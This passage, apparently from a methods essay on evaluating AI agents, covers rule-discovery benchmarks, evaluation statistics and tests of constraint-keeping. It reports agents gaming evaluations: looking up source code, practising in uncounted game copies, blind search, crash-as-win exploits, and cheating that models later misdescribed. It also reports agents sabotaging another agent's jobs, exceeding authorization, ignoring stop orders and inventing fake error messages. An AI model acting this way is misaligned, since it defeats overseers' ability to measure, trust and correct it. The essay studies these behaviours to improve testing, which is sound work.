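A display control gives the agent the same situation in a form that is easier to read. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used one on three sets of picture puzzles similar to the early ARC tasks, in which a model infers a rule from examples. A model first described each picture in words, and then a model solved the puzzle using both the descriptions and the pictures.

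The important precaution was to describe each picture separately, because a model that saw all the examples together might mention only the features that change, and so give away part of the rule. In an interactive test, the examiner should likewise have each screen described without reference to the others.

This two-stage method worked better than giving the same model only the pictures. Wang and colleagues read the models' reasoning and traced about 80% of failures to misperceived pictures. That figure probably overstates how many failures better sight would have prevented, because they attributed each failure to the earliest mistake. A model that misread a picture might also have inferred the wrong rule from a correct description.

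Battleday and colleagues changed five public ARC-AGI-3 games more drastically, rewriting them as short strings. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games, completed every level of all five. It took a median of 24 steps per level, compared with 23 for people.

The tests of the original and rewritten games differed in more than the display. Some of the original puzzles are spatial, and a line of text can't fully reproduce them. The DiG-bench harness kept the model's reasoning between moves, whereas ARC's official harness at the time discarded it. The results for the rewritten games also include the best of several runs, some with a harness that could run code. These results suggest that Gemini could discover rules of roughly this difficulty, but they can't show how much of its trouble with the originals came from the display.

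Ning and colleagues made a cleaner comparison. Their usual harness shows the WITNESS board as text, with a legend that names the symbols. They replaced this with the raw grid of 64 by 64 cells and left everything else unchanged. In a further version, they also removed the harness's memory and its other support. The table shows RHAE on the first five levels of the private games:

| Harness | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
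|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, with a text board | 30.6 | 22.8 | 24.6 | 6.4 |
| Usual, with the raw grid | 30.3 | 11.0 | 8.7 | 1.0 |
| Minimal, with the raw grid | 11.3 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Replacing the text board with the raw grid barely changed Opus 5's score but cut Kimi K3's by nearly two thirds. Kimi K3 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.8 with the text board and slightly lower with the grid, so the order of two models can depend on the display. Opus 5 lost most of its score only when it also lost the memory and other support.

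A text board may remove part of the discovery task, however, because its legend already specifies which cells form an object. If the examiner counts finding the objects as part of discovery, the raw grid is the right test, and the text board measures how well the agent does once it has been given the objects.

### Changing memory and tools

Memory can make the difference between a poor score and a nearly perfect one. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort scored 17.5% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 98.0% with the one that preserved its reasoning. The second score shows that the model needs little reasoning to discover the rules of these games if it can keep the results, though the first score alone might suggest that it needs a lot. With the standard harness, the model even scored higher with reasoning effort set to "none" (35.2%) than at the low setting.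 GPT-5.6 Sol had shown a similar dependence on memory in OpenAI's tests.

The form of the memory matters as well. In the games of Li and colleagues, an agent plays the same game five or ten times, and they compared different ways of carrying experience from one attempt to the next. These are the average scores with two models:

| What the agent kept between attempts | Kimi K3 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
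| Nothing | 31.9 | 36.6 |
| Lessons it had written | 40.4 | 48.8 |
| Complete records of its play | 48.0 | 48.2 |

Li and colleagues argue that complete records can be better than summaries because a summary may turn one bad result into a firm rule. In a game about making gems, one failed combination led a harness to add an instruction to avoid many others, including one that would have worked. Their scores support the advantage of complete records for Kimi K3, but not for Opus 5, which did as well with written lessons.

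An agent can also improve over repeated attempts by remembering which moves worked, without knowing why. To detect this, Li and colleagues changed the characters, objects or layout between attempts in half of the games but kept the underlying rule. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per attempt when these details stayed the same and by only 2.2 when they changed. Opus 5's rate fell much less, from 4.1 to 3.5. Some of the weaker agents kept choosing the same position on a menu after the menu had changed.

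Results with tools are harder to interpret, because code can replace discovery as well as planning. Prime Agent, a harness that lets a model write and run programs, raised Opus 5's score on WITNESS from 30.6 to 68.1 and Qwen3.8-27B's from 6.4 to 26.6. But some of the programs submitted path after path until the game accepted one. Ning and colleagues rescored the runs, looking for the first level where a program had made three or more failed submissions in one go or had played without the model's attention. They gave no credit for that level or any after it. Opus 5's score fell to 55.3 and Qwen's to 23.5, both still far above their scores without code.

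A much stricter count, which stopped giving credit as soon as code had produced the winning moves, gave Opus 5 a score of 4.4. The model had scored 30.6 in a harness with no code, so the 4.4 shows only that code was involved in most of its successes, not what it can do unaided. A program that works out a path from a rule the model has found is a legitimate planning tool, and an examiner who wants to allow it can limit failed submissions instead of banning code.

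Prime Agent did not improve Opus 5's results on the two hardest tiers of DiG-bench. Other harnesses with coding tools didn't help on those tiers either, in the two cases where Battleday and colleagues could compare the same model with and without them. They concluded that existing harnesses offer limited help with discovery, but Schema later raised GPT-6 Astra's average from 8.7 public games to 19.3 at medium reasoning effort. One plausible explanation is that DiG-bench gives a program less opportunity to succeed by guessing, so code helps mainly when the agent uses it to check its ideas about the rules, as Schema requires.

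### Is discovery one skill?

If discovery is one general skill, training an agent to find rules in one kind of environment should help it in others. Ning and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.8-27B on 22 WITNESS games, rewarding it mainly for each level it solved. On the private games, whose rules were not in the training set, its RHAE rose from 2.1 to 5.4, and the number of levels it solved rose from 67 to 122 out of 1,700. The starting score is lower than the model's usual 6.4 because its reasoning mode was switched off in these runs.

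The trained model also improved by an average of 4.1 percentage points on four outside benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.1 to 6.2:

| Outside benchmark | What it measures | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| CipherBank | Messages decoded from invented ciphers | +4.8 |
| PhysGym | Physical laws found by experiment | +3.4 |
| WILT | Wrong rules eliminated by the first five tests | +2.3 |
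| Number puzzles of Jhaveri and colleagues | Tests that go against the model's hypothesis | +6.1 |

The gains are clearest for CipherBank and WILT. The largest gain is the least certain, with a confidence interval that includes zero, and it isn't measured as a success rate. Without the benchmark that showed this gain, the average gain is 3.5 points. The mixed results on negative tests showed that making more of them isn't always an improvement.

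A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, gained nothing from the same training. A model may need some minimum ability before it can learn from these games, but Qwen3.5-9B also belongs to an older generation, so size may not be the reason.

It isn't clear that the larger model learned to discover rules. After ten rounds of training, its score on the eight public test games rose from 8.0 to 15.9 without the rules. With the rules, it rose from 10.1 to 47.7, even though more than half of the trained model's replies contained no plan, often because it ran out of space while reasoning about the rules. The training evidently made the model much better at using rules it was given. Half of these games combine rules from the training set, so familiarity may explain part of the improvement. To isolate the effect of practising discovery, a researcher could train a second copy of the model on the same games with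 the rules provided. If that copy improved just as much on the outside benchmarks, the gain on those benchmarks would not come from learning to discover.

The way different benchmarks rank the same models is another source of evidence. Six models appear in the results of both WITNESS and Learn2Play Bench, and three of them also played all 70 DiG-bench games:

| Model | WITNESS, first five levels | Learn2Play Bench, average score | DiG-bench, games won |
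|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.6 | 53.8 | 71% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.6 | 56.1 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 24.6 | 50.2 | 23% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.0 | 41.1 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7.1 | 38.2 | 4% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 6.9 | 51.1 | – |

The rank correlation between the first two columns is 0.6. Most of the disagreement comes from Qwen 3.8 Max, which is last on WITNESS and third on Learn2Play Bench. Without it the correlation is 0.9, though five models are too few to draw a firm conclusion. The harness also affects the order. GPT-5.6 Sol's average on Learn2Play Bench rises from 41.1 to 54.8 in Codex, which would put it above Opus 5's score in the table.

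Rankings can also change within a single benchmark. Fable 5 leads on the first five levels of WITNESS, which introduce the rules. Over all 20 levels, Astra Pro, a version of GPT-6 Astra, leads by 12.8 to Fable 5's 8.3. Astra Pro finished ten of its 85 runs, while Fable 5 finished two. The later levels have larger grids and depend more on planning, so one possible explanation is that Fable 5 is better at finding the rules and Astra Pro is better at using them.

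Benchmarks would broadly agree if discovery were one skill, but they would also agree if some models were better at reasoning, reading and planning in general. Researchers had the same difficulty with microworlds, where people's scores correlated with their general intelligence. A better test would run the rule-given control on many models in several environments and measure how much each model's score drops when it isn't given the rules. If the same models had the largest drops in every environment, even among models that do equally well with the rules, that would be good evidence for a separate discovery skill. Until someone finds that pattern, a high score on one benchmark is weak evidence that an agent will find the rules of a very different system.

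## Running the test and reading the result

Suppose a company must choose between two agents, A and B, for office software whose business rules nobody has written down. It hires an examiner to find out which agent discovers such rules more often. This example and its numbers are invented, but the reasons for the numbers would apply to a real test.

### The plan

The examiner builds small simulated office systems, called worlds. In each world, an agent edits records, watches what changes, and then predicts whether each of ten new edits will trigger the hidden rule. The agent passes if all ten predictions are right, which would happen about once in 1,024 tries by random guessing. The examiner picks the new edits so that an agent relying on one of the most likely wrong rules would make incorrect predictions.

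| Choice | Invented figure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds | 60 | Enough to detect a 15-point gap, the smallest that would change the company's decision |
| Runs per world | 4 for each agent | More runs would add cost but little precision |
| Budget | Three times the probes that the examiner's best program needs in that world | An agent can waste some probes and still win |
| Conditions | Rules hidden; rules given (one run per world) | The second condition tests whether an agent can use a rule it knows |
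| Human players | 150 people, four worlds each | Ten people try each world, and if 30% of people can solve it, all ten will fail only 3% of the time |
| Cost limit | $20 a run | Five times the cost of a typical trial run |

Before the main test, both agents answer the ten questions in 66 candidate worlds without probing. The examiner drops the six worlds that either agent wins this way, because they wouldn't test discovery. The examiner also fixes the analysis in advance, so nobody can pick the most flattering one later.

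### How uncertain one score is

The figures of 60 worlds and four runs come from the arithmetic of uncertainty, which is easier to follow with a real score, such as Claude Opus 5's 50 wins in the 70 games of DiG-bench. Battleday and colleagues ran most of those games only once. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the standard error of a win rate p over n games:

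$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.714 \times 0.286}{70}} = 0.054$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which is about 11 points here. This gives a range of 61% to 82% for Opus 5's win rate.

That interval applies to games like these in general, and it treats the 70 as a random sample of them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a model's accuracy on the wider population of similar questions from its accuracy on the benchmark's own questions. For the benchmark's own questions, the only uncertainty is variation between runs, so the interval is narrower. According to NIST's *New Report* on the guidance, two models can differ significantly on a benchmark's own questions but not on the wider population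 of similar ones. The company cares about the wider population, because its own software isn't one of the 60 worlds.

Chance alone can change an agent's score by several points. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs on a set of software-repair tasks. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was used, and setting the model's randomness to its minimum did not remove the variation. On four research tasks in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 42% of agent configurations finished in some runs but not in others.

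### Why more runs can't replace more games

Repeating a game reduces the luck in that game's result, but it reveals nothing about games outside the test. For M games with K runs each, the variance of the average score is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\tau^2 + q/K}{M}$$

where τ² is how much the agent's true win rate varies between games and q is the average variance from run to run. More runs shrink only q/K, while more games shrink everything. If true win rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, τ² is 1/12 and q is 1/6, which gives these intervals:

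| Games | Runs of each | Total runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1 | 70 | ±11.7 points |
| 70 | 10 | 700 | ±7.4 points |
| 700 | 1 | 700 | ±3.7 points |

Even unlimited runs of the same 70 games would leave an uncertainty of ±6.8 points. A common mistake is to count every run as a new game, which makes the standard error too small. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and calculated a standard error of 7.3 points, compared with 2.5 points when the 400 runs were treated as independent.

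Worlds that resemble each other cause the same problem. If the examiner made the 60 worlds by varying 12 templates, and results within a template had a correlation of 0.5, the 60 would give about as much information as 20 independent worlds. Levels of a single game are related in the same way. Miller found that accounting for this correlation tripled the standard error on one reading test that had many questions about each passage.

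### Comparing two agents on the same worlds

Some worlds are hard for everyone, so the examiner gives both agents the same 60. Subtracting B's win rate from A's in each world removes the difficulty they share, and the examiner then analyses the 60 differences. Miller's formula for the number of worlds needed is

$$M = \frac{7.85\,(\omega^2 + q_A/K + q_B/K)}{\delta^2}$$

where δ is the gap to detect and ω² is how much the true gap between the agents varies from world to world. The 7.85 provides an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of size δ, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gap.

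If both agents' win rates are spread evenly and have a correlation of 0.5, ω² is 1/12. (Miller's worked example uses 1/9, which is an arithmetic slip. It raises the number of questions needed to detect a three-point gap from 727 to 969.) For a 15-point gap, the examiner needs:

| Runs per world | Worlds | Runs per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 146 |
| 2 | 88 | 176 |
| 4 | 59 | 236 |
| 10 | 41 | 410 |

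Using 60 worlds with four runs each is better than using 146 worlds with one run each. The 146-world design would need the fewest runs, but each world takes days to write and check, while a run costs a few dollars.

Smaller gaps take many more runs to detect because halving δ quadruples the number of runs needed. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation that, for a fixed set of 500 software tasks, detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs of the set and detecting a one-point gain takes about 36.

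### Shortcuts that look like discovery

An agent may also win a world without discovering the rule. For measurement purposes, NIST counts any solution that violates the evaluator's intent as cheating, whether or not the agent broke a stated rule. This is sensible, since an unintended solution makes the score misleading even if the agent did nothing wrong.

One shortcut is to find the source code. In *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), the hidden rule is a whole program. The agent can run the program and read its documentation, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. When the researchers gave four models internet access and told them not to cheat, a majority of nine AI judges found violations in 20% to 36% of tasks for three of the models. In most of these runs, the model had looked up the original code. The rates are rough, because the judges disagreed on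 40% to 57% of those models' tasks. The standard version of the test blocks internet access.

Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecFirst*, use the same 200 programs but split the work between two agents. One explores the program and writes a specification, then the other writes the code. Their instructions forbid recovering the original source or taking the program file apart with tools such as disassemblers. The agents work in a sealed container with no network, an automated judge searches their commands for copied repositories, package downloads and disassembler calls, and any violation earns a zero.

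These measures address looking up a solution, but they can't detect a model that remembers one from training, because remembering requires no command. Yang and colleagues tried to prevent recall by making models write in a different language from the original. Scores fell for two Claude Opus models but rose for all three GPT models. The change evidently affected more than recall, so this control is hard to interpret. In a rule-discovery test, the clearest sign of recall is that the agent states a correct rule before its probes could have supported it, which is why the invented examiner starts with a round without probes.

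With GPT-5.5, SpecFirst's separate exploring stage raised the average share of tests passed from 59.0% to 65.1%, but it more than doubled the cost. Chen and colleagues argue that extra computing doesn't explain the gain, because agents without the stage always stopped before reaching their limits. Those agents might still have improved if told to keep exploring, so a fairer control would give them that instruction and the same budget as agents with the stage.

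Restarting can give an agent extra, uncounted tries. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, describes an early ARC-AGI-3 harness in which an agent could open a second copy of the game and practise there without using up scored actions. The later harness rejects a second connection. A transcript may show only that the agent ran a script, so the examiner should also compare the number of actions in the environment's log with the number counted in the score.

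A program that searches blindly can win too. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, the two best entries in its 2025 preview competition tried as many actions as they could in the hope of hitting a winning combination, and the winner scored 12.58%. In a transcript, blind search appears as repeated failed attempts with no change of hypothesis between them. Faults in the environment can also produce wins. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) reports that clicking without coordinates crashed the game engine in 18 of the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, and that the surrounding software recorded the crash as a win. The examiner should therefore check that the final state meets the goal.

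Reading every transcript by hand is slow, so NIST recommends using AI reviewers to read them. The reviewers work better when given examples of what to flag and what to ignore, and a description of the intended solution. NIST started with reviewers that flagged too much, had people check the flags, and tightened the instructions. In its own logs, NIST found that GPT-5 had fetched an online walkthrough of a hacking challenge and submitted the answer from it.

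Asking an agent what it did is no substitute for examining its actions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked attempted to cheat on some of its cybersecurity tests. When asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating.

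In the invented test, AI reviewers read all 480 runs with hidden rules and flag any that appear to use a shortcut. A person then reads every flagged run and a random 60 of the others. If none of those 60 contains a shortcut, the true rate of shortcuts among unflagged runs is probably below 5%. Any run that used a shortcut counts as a loss.

### Runs that hit a limit

An agent that runs out of money or time while slowly working towards the answer gets the same score as one that was lost. An overall timeout rate can also hide differences between models. In ProgramBench, only 1.9% of all runs reached the six-hour limit, but 29 of those roughly 34 runs came from Claude Opus 4.6, which had 200 runs in total.

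Battleday and colleagues also count a stopped run as a loss. Most runs had a $200 limit, but GPT-5.5 had a $100 limit, and several open models had a 12-hour limit instead, so server speed could affect those models' scores. These limits stopped one run by Opus 5, six by Kimi K3, and five by Claude Fable 5. Claude Fable 5 played only the 20 hardest games, so its score on them could be up to 25 points too low. A simple remedy is to report the score twice, once with stopped runs as losses and once with them as wins.

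If a technical failure interrupts some games, the whole set should be rerun. Rodionov points out that hard games take longer and so are more likely to be interrupted by a crash. Rerunning only the interrupted games would give the agent a second chance mainly at games it was struggling with. When a computer restarted partway through a set of 25 games, Rodionov discarded the whole set and began again.

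### The invented result

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs won, rules hidden | 150 of 240 (62.5%) | 114 of 240 (47.5%) |
| Worlds won at least once in four runs | 52 of 60 | 45 of 60 |
| Worlds won in all four runs | 20 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Worlds won with the rules given | 57 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Runs stopped by the cost limit | 3 | 12 |

A leads by 15 points, with a 95% interval from 5 to 25. Ignoring the pairing would have widened the interval to between 2 and 28. Counting all 12 of B's stopped runs as wins, and none of A's, would shrink the lead to 10 points. People won 55% of their attempts, which is too close to A's score to establish that A beats a typical player.

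The second and third rows of the table show what researchers call pass@4 (the share of worlds won at least once in four tries) and pass^4 (the share won all four times). Two agents with the same average can differ greatly on both. An agent that always wins in 70% of worlds and always loses in the rest scores 70% on each. An agent with a 70% chance in every world wins at least once in 99% of them, but wins all four times in only 24%. Pass@4 matters if the company's staff can recognise a wrong rule and ask the agent to try again. If the agent will work unattended, pass^4 matters, and A won every time in only a third of the worlds.

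B also did worse than A when both were given the rules, so some of B's hidden-rule losses probably came from trouble using the rules. In the 46 worlds that both agents won with the rules given, A won 70% of its hidden-rule runs and B won 61%. The interval around that nine-point gap extends about 12 points either way, so it includes zero. The company has good reason to choose A, but the test hasn't shown that A is better at *discovering* rules.

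### Questions to ask about a published score

The same checks work on a score that somebody else has published, such as Opus 5's 50 wins in 70 games:

| Question | Answer for Opus 5 on DiG-bench |
|---|---|
| What did a win require? | Completing every level of a game, without having to state its rules |
| How many separate games and runs? | 70 games, mostly run once, so 61% to 82% for similar games |
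| How did the researchers treat repeated runs? | They averaged them in the main comparison |
| What did the harness provide? | The history of play, the model's earlier reasoning and a tool for making one move at a time |
| Which shortcuts were possible? | Lookup and search by program were not, and recall is unlikely because the games were new |
| How many runs hit a limit? | One, so the score could be 51 at most |
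| Did the same model play with the rules given? | No, only Gemini 3.1 Pro did |
| How did people do? | At least one person won each game at the first attempt, but the typical success rate is unknown |

The claim is good evidence that Opus 5 can work out enough of the rules to win most games of this kind. It also supports a comparison with Kimi K3, which won about 16 games, because luck is very unlikely to produce a gap of 34. It would be much weaker evidence that Opus 5 is better than a model with 45 wins. If the two models had different results in 15 games, and Opus 5 won ten of those, tossing a coin for each of the 15 would produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time.

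## Measuring what an agent does when it finds a constraint

An agent that learns it may not export customer records can stop, ask for permission or export them anyway. An agent can be good at recognising constraints but bad at obeying them, or the reverse. For each constraint in a test, the examiner should therefore record whether the agent encountered it, whether it recognised it, and whether it then stopped, asked or carried on.

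### Two agents with nearly the same violation rate

In a hypothetical example, two agents each work through 80 office tasks, each with one constraint the agent could break. Continuing the task despite the constraint counts as a violation.

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints met | 80 | 80 |
| Constraints recognised | 60 | 78 |
| Carried on after recognising the constraint | 6 of 60 (10%) | 14 of 78 (18%) |
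| Carried on without recognising it | 10 of 20 | 1 of 2 |
| All violations | 16 of 80 (20%) | 15 of 80 (19%) |

The two agents need different remedies, even though their overall rates are similar. The first agent mostly overlooks constraints. If clearer notices made it recognise all 80, and it still carried on 10% of the time, its violations would fall from 16 to 8. The same notices would hardly help the second agent, which would still have about 14 violations.

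The first agent also stayed within a constraint ten times without recognising it, perhaps because it happened to choose a different action. The examiner shouldn't count those ten cases as restraint, because the agent complied by luck.

Even so, these numbers aren't enough to conclude that the first agent is better at keeping constraints. The eight-point gap has a 95% interval of plus or minus 11 points, and reliably detecting a gap of that size would take about 300 recognised constraints per agent. The two percentages also come from different sets of constraints. The first agent may have recognised only the most obvious ones, which may be easier to keep, so it is fairer to compare the agents on the constraints both recognised.

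### Finding out what the agent recognised

The environment's log records what an agent did and what information it received, so it can show whether the agent encountered a constraint. But an agent can receive information without recognising what it means. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail. In one version the agent should act, and in the other something makes acting wrong, such as conflicting evidence or a failed tool. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. When the reason to stop appeared only during the task, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen that reason in a tool's output. This figure doesn't separate agents that overlooked the reason from agents that disregarded it.

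One method is to present the same case both as a question and as a task. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this with 328 risky cases. Models recognised the risk more than 98% of the time in a short description and 60% to 88% of the time in a full record of an agent's actions. When they had to act in the same situations, they behaved safely only 5% to 26% of the time. The models are old, and the cases came from runs in which an agent had already acted riskily, so the 5% to 26% range is weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary tasks.

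A similar gap appears in newer models. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) had ten models judge proposed actions and then do the same tasks with tools. Every model asked the user less often when acting than its judgements suggested. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgements but asked in only 4.2% of the tasks. The two settings differed in several ways, including whether the model saw a proposed action, so the cause of the gap is unclear. A questionnaire about constraints evidently can't replace a test in which the agent acts.

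Evidence from inside models also suggests that a correct judgement may have little influence on the action. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, found that three open models sometimes judged that a policy blocked an action but still preferred that action to the alternatives. Altering a model's internal state to push its judgement towards "block" shifted its choice of action less than 11% as much as an alteration aimed directly at the action. An agent that answers correctly when asked about a constraint may therefore not be using that knowledge when it acts.

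Better evidence comes from what the agent writes just before acting, or from questioning a copy of the session at that point. The timing matters because agents can lose track of constraints. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which models received eight formatting rules near the start of a long conversation. As the conversation grew, the models became less likely to follow prohibitions but kept following requirements to include something. If an agent states a prohibition early and breaks it much later, questioning a copy from just before the violation can help show whether the agent had forgotten the prohibition or was disregarding it.

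### A notice to stay out

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) most clearly separates noticing a constraint from obeying it. An agent logs in to a server to check how much disk space is free. The server displays a notice that automated access is prohibited and that AI agents should disconnect and report the notice. The login works and nothing blocks the agent, so it disconnects only if it chooses to.

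Each of five models got 20 runs. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 withdrew in all 20, GPT-4o in 15 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11. Llama 3.3 70B registered the notice in only three runs and continued in all three. The other 17 runs can't show whether it would withdraw after registering the notice.

Two controls make the result more convincing. Without any notice, the agents finished the task in 98 of 100 runs, so the task's difficulty doesn't explain the withdrawals. With milder notices, which contained only a request to slow down or be careful, the agents withdrew in none of the 176 runs in which they saw the notice. They were evidently responding to the notice's content and not just to the presence of an official warning.

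In another experiment, the agent was partway through checking the server when it received an order to stop, either in the output of a command or as a message in the conversation.

| Models | Where the order appeared | Mentioned the order | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | conversation | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | command output | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

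The violation rate alone would not distinguish the first two rows, because it would be 100% in both. The middle column shows that the models noticed the order once it was moved to the conversation, but the two OpenAI models still had trouble obeying it. Gemini had little trouble noticing or obeying it. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the experimental design is now more useful than the scores.

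The measure of noticing relies on the agent's final message. The OpenAI models tended to finish the work and then mention the order, so we can't tell exactly when they recognised it. Munirathinam also corrected an earlier measure that searched for the word "recuse", because it matched the name of the test account, "recuse-demo", in a run with no halt order.

Counting commands can mislead too. In a smaller test, four sessions of the coding agent Claude Code each ran one command before withdrawing, because the login returned the notice and the command's output together. A simple count would have recorded four violations, even though each agent stopped as soon as it could read the notice.

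### Constraints that nobody states

Users often leave a constraint unsaid because they assume it is obvious. Someone who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space probably expects it to spare files that have no backup. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) contains 205 scenarios of this kind for a simulated iPhone. The agent can discover each unstated requirement by looking around, for example by checking the backup status, but it isn't told to look. It passes a scenario only if it meets every requirement.

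The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of the scenarios, though it met an average of 72.7% of the requirements per scenario. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed, so the low pass rate is partly a product of the selection and can't be used to estimate how often agents overlook such requirements in ordinary use. Some of the requirements also aren't constraints, such as changing the sound settings so that two people sharing a pair of earphones each hear everything. The 56 scenarios about irreversible damage are closer to the subject, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest on those, at 50%.

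An agent passes only if it both finds the constraint and obeys it, so a failing score doesn't show which step went wrong. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 partly failed runs in which the agent could have found what it needed. In one recurring pattern, agents acted without looking for more information. An examiner can measure this directly from the log. If an agent deletes a file without checking for a backup, it failed to look. If it checks, learns that there is no backup and deletes the file anyway, it either didn't see why that mattered or ignored it.

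An agent that is cautious in general can also appear to be good at finding constraints. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, tested 14 models on unstated constraints and found that every prompt they tried as a remedy also made the models more cautious when no constraint applied. Each scenario therefore needs a matching version without the constraint, in which the agent should go ahead.

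### Keeping to an assignment when nothing prevents more

*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) tests agents under an explicit constraint. Two agents running on the same model each receive a written assignment to prepare one software release. The permissions on their shared platform let either agent cancel or restart the other's jobs, but doing so is a violation. A program detects violations from the log, without using a model's judgement.

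Kanchi kept the assignments and permissions the same and varied three other things. An agent's score depended either on its own result or on beating the other agent. The list of suggested actions either included or left out the actions against the other agent's jobs. The list also either did or didn't state what such an action would achieve. The table gives the number of episodes with a violation, out of 52:

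| Score depends on | Action listed | Effect stated | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| either | no | either | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| own result | yes | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| own result | yes | yes | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| beating the other | yes | no | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| beating the other | yes | yes | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The tools for interfering were available in every row. An examiner who tested only the first row's conditions would have concluded that Claude Sonnet 4.5 always keeps to its assignment, while testing only the last row's would have led to the conclusion that it never does. A model's violation rate therefore depends on the test conditions, so a test should vary the temptation as well as the constraint.

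The experiment measures whether agents keep a constraint much better than it measures whether they recognise one. In 88% of the violations on this platform, the agent's reasoning mentioned the scoring formula or its standing against the other agent, but this doesn't show whether the agent was also considering its assignment. The pressure may also have been greater than intended. A perfect player could finish the release without interfering, yet the agent that started behind didn't finish in any of 1,247 episodes. Before the main test, an examiner should confirm that real agents can succeed while keeping the constraint.

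Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, committed no violations in 100 episodes. The most direct comparison with other models used fewer episodes. In a second environment, a queue of security incidents, the two newer models each committed violations in 0 of 10 episodes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 each did so in 9 of 10 under the same conditions. When the newer models refused, they mentioned harm or fairness about 88% of the time and whose job it was only about 28% of the time. They kept the constraint, but often for a reason that would not apply if breaking it hurt nobody.

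An examiner can test whether agents are less careful when overstepping is harmless. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran four models in three harnesses on 286 tasks, and the agents did something outside their instructions 19.2% of the time. In 91 pairs of tasks, overstepping caused direct harm in one task but not the other. The rate of overstepping was 17.9% with harm and 20.8% without, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap was clearer for Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 17.9% with harm and 24.4% without. The study didn't include the two newer Claude models, so it doesn't show how they would behave.

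The definition of a violation also has to match what the examiner cares about. In the incident queue, an agent could delay the other agent by exaggerating the urgency of its own incident. Exaggerating stayed within its assignment, so a count of actions on the other agent's work would not include it.

### Refusals that look like faults

*From Denial to Detour* (Lian, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) found that all nine models tested were less likely to continue by another route after a stated denial than after a technical fault, and that they treated an unexplained failure much like a fault. This is reasonable, since trying again is usually right when something is broken. If the environment returns only "failed", the agent can't tell whether the action was forbidden or broken, so the examiner shouldn't count its next attempt as disobedience. A good test includes a stated denial, a stated fault and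 an unexplained failure of the same action, but scores only the first two.

An examiner can also make the opposite mistake and take an agent's refusal for a technical fault. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026) describes an agent that, under conflicting instructions, presented three invented error messages as real system failures. Invented obstacles of some kind appeared in six of eight long sessions. An examiner who trusted the messages would have discarded those runs as technical failures. Comparing the messages with the system's log shows whether any error occurred.

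Liu and colleagues found that in 17.8% of the runs where an agent should have held back, it took no forbidden action but never said that it was refusing or why. They count this as a failure, which makes sense for an office assistant because the user may think the work is done. But a measure of whether the agent kept the constraint should count these silent stops separately from violations.

An agent that returns no output can avoid violations without deciding to comply. GPT-6 Astra had no violations in 30 episodes of Kanchi's incident queue, but it and another model returned no text on 92% to 96% of calls, so Kanchi rightly does not treat the zero as evidence of restraint. A control task in which the agent should act would show whether it could act at all.

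### Ambiguous constraints

Some constraints are unclear even to people. Pochampally asked three computer science students to label 156 scenarios with one of four responses: act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. All three agreed on 79 scenarios, two agreed on 70, and each chose a different response on the remaining seven.

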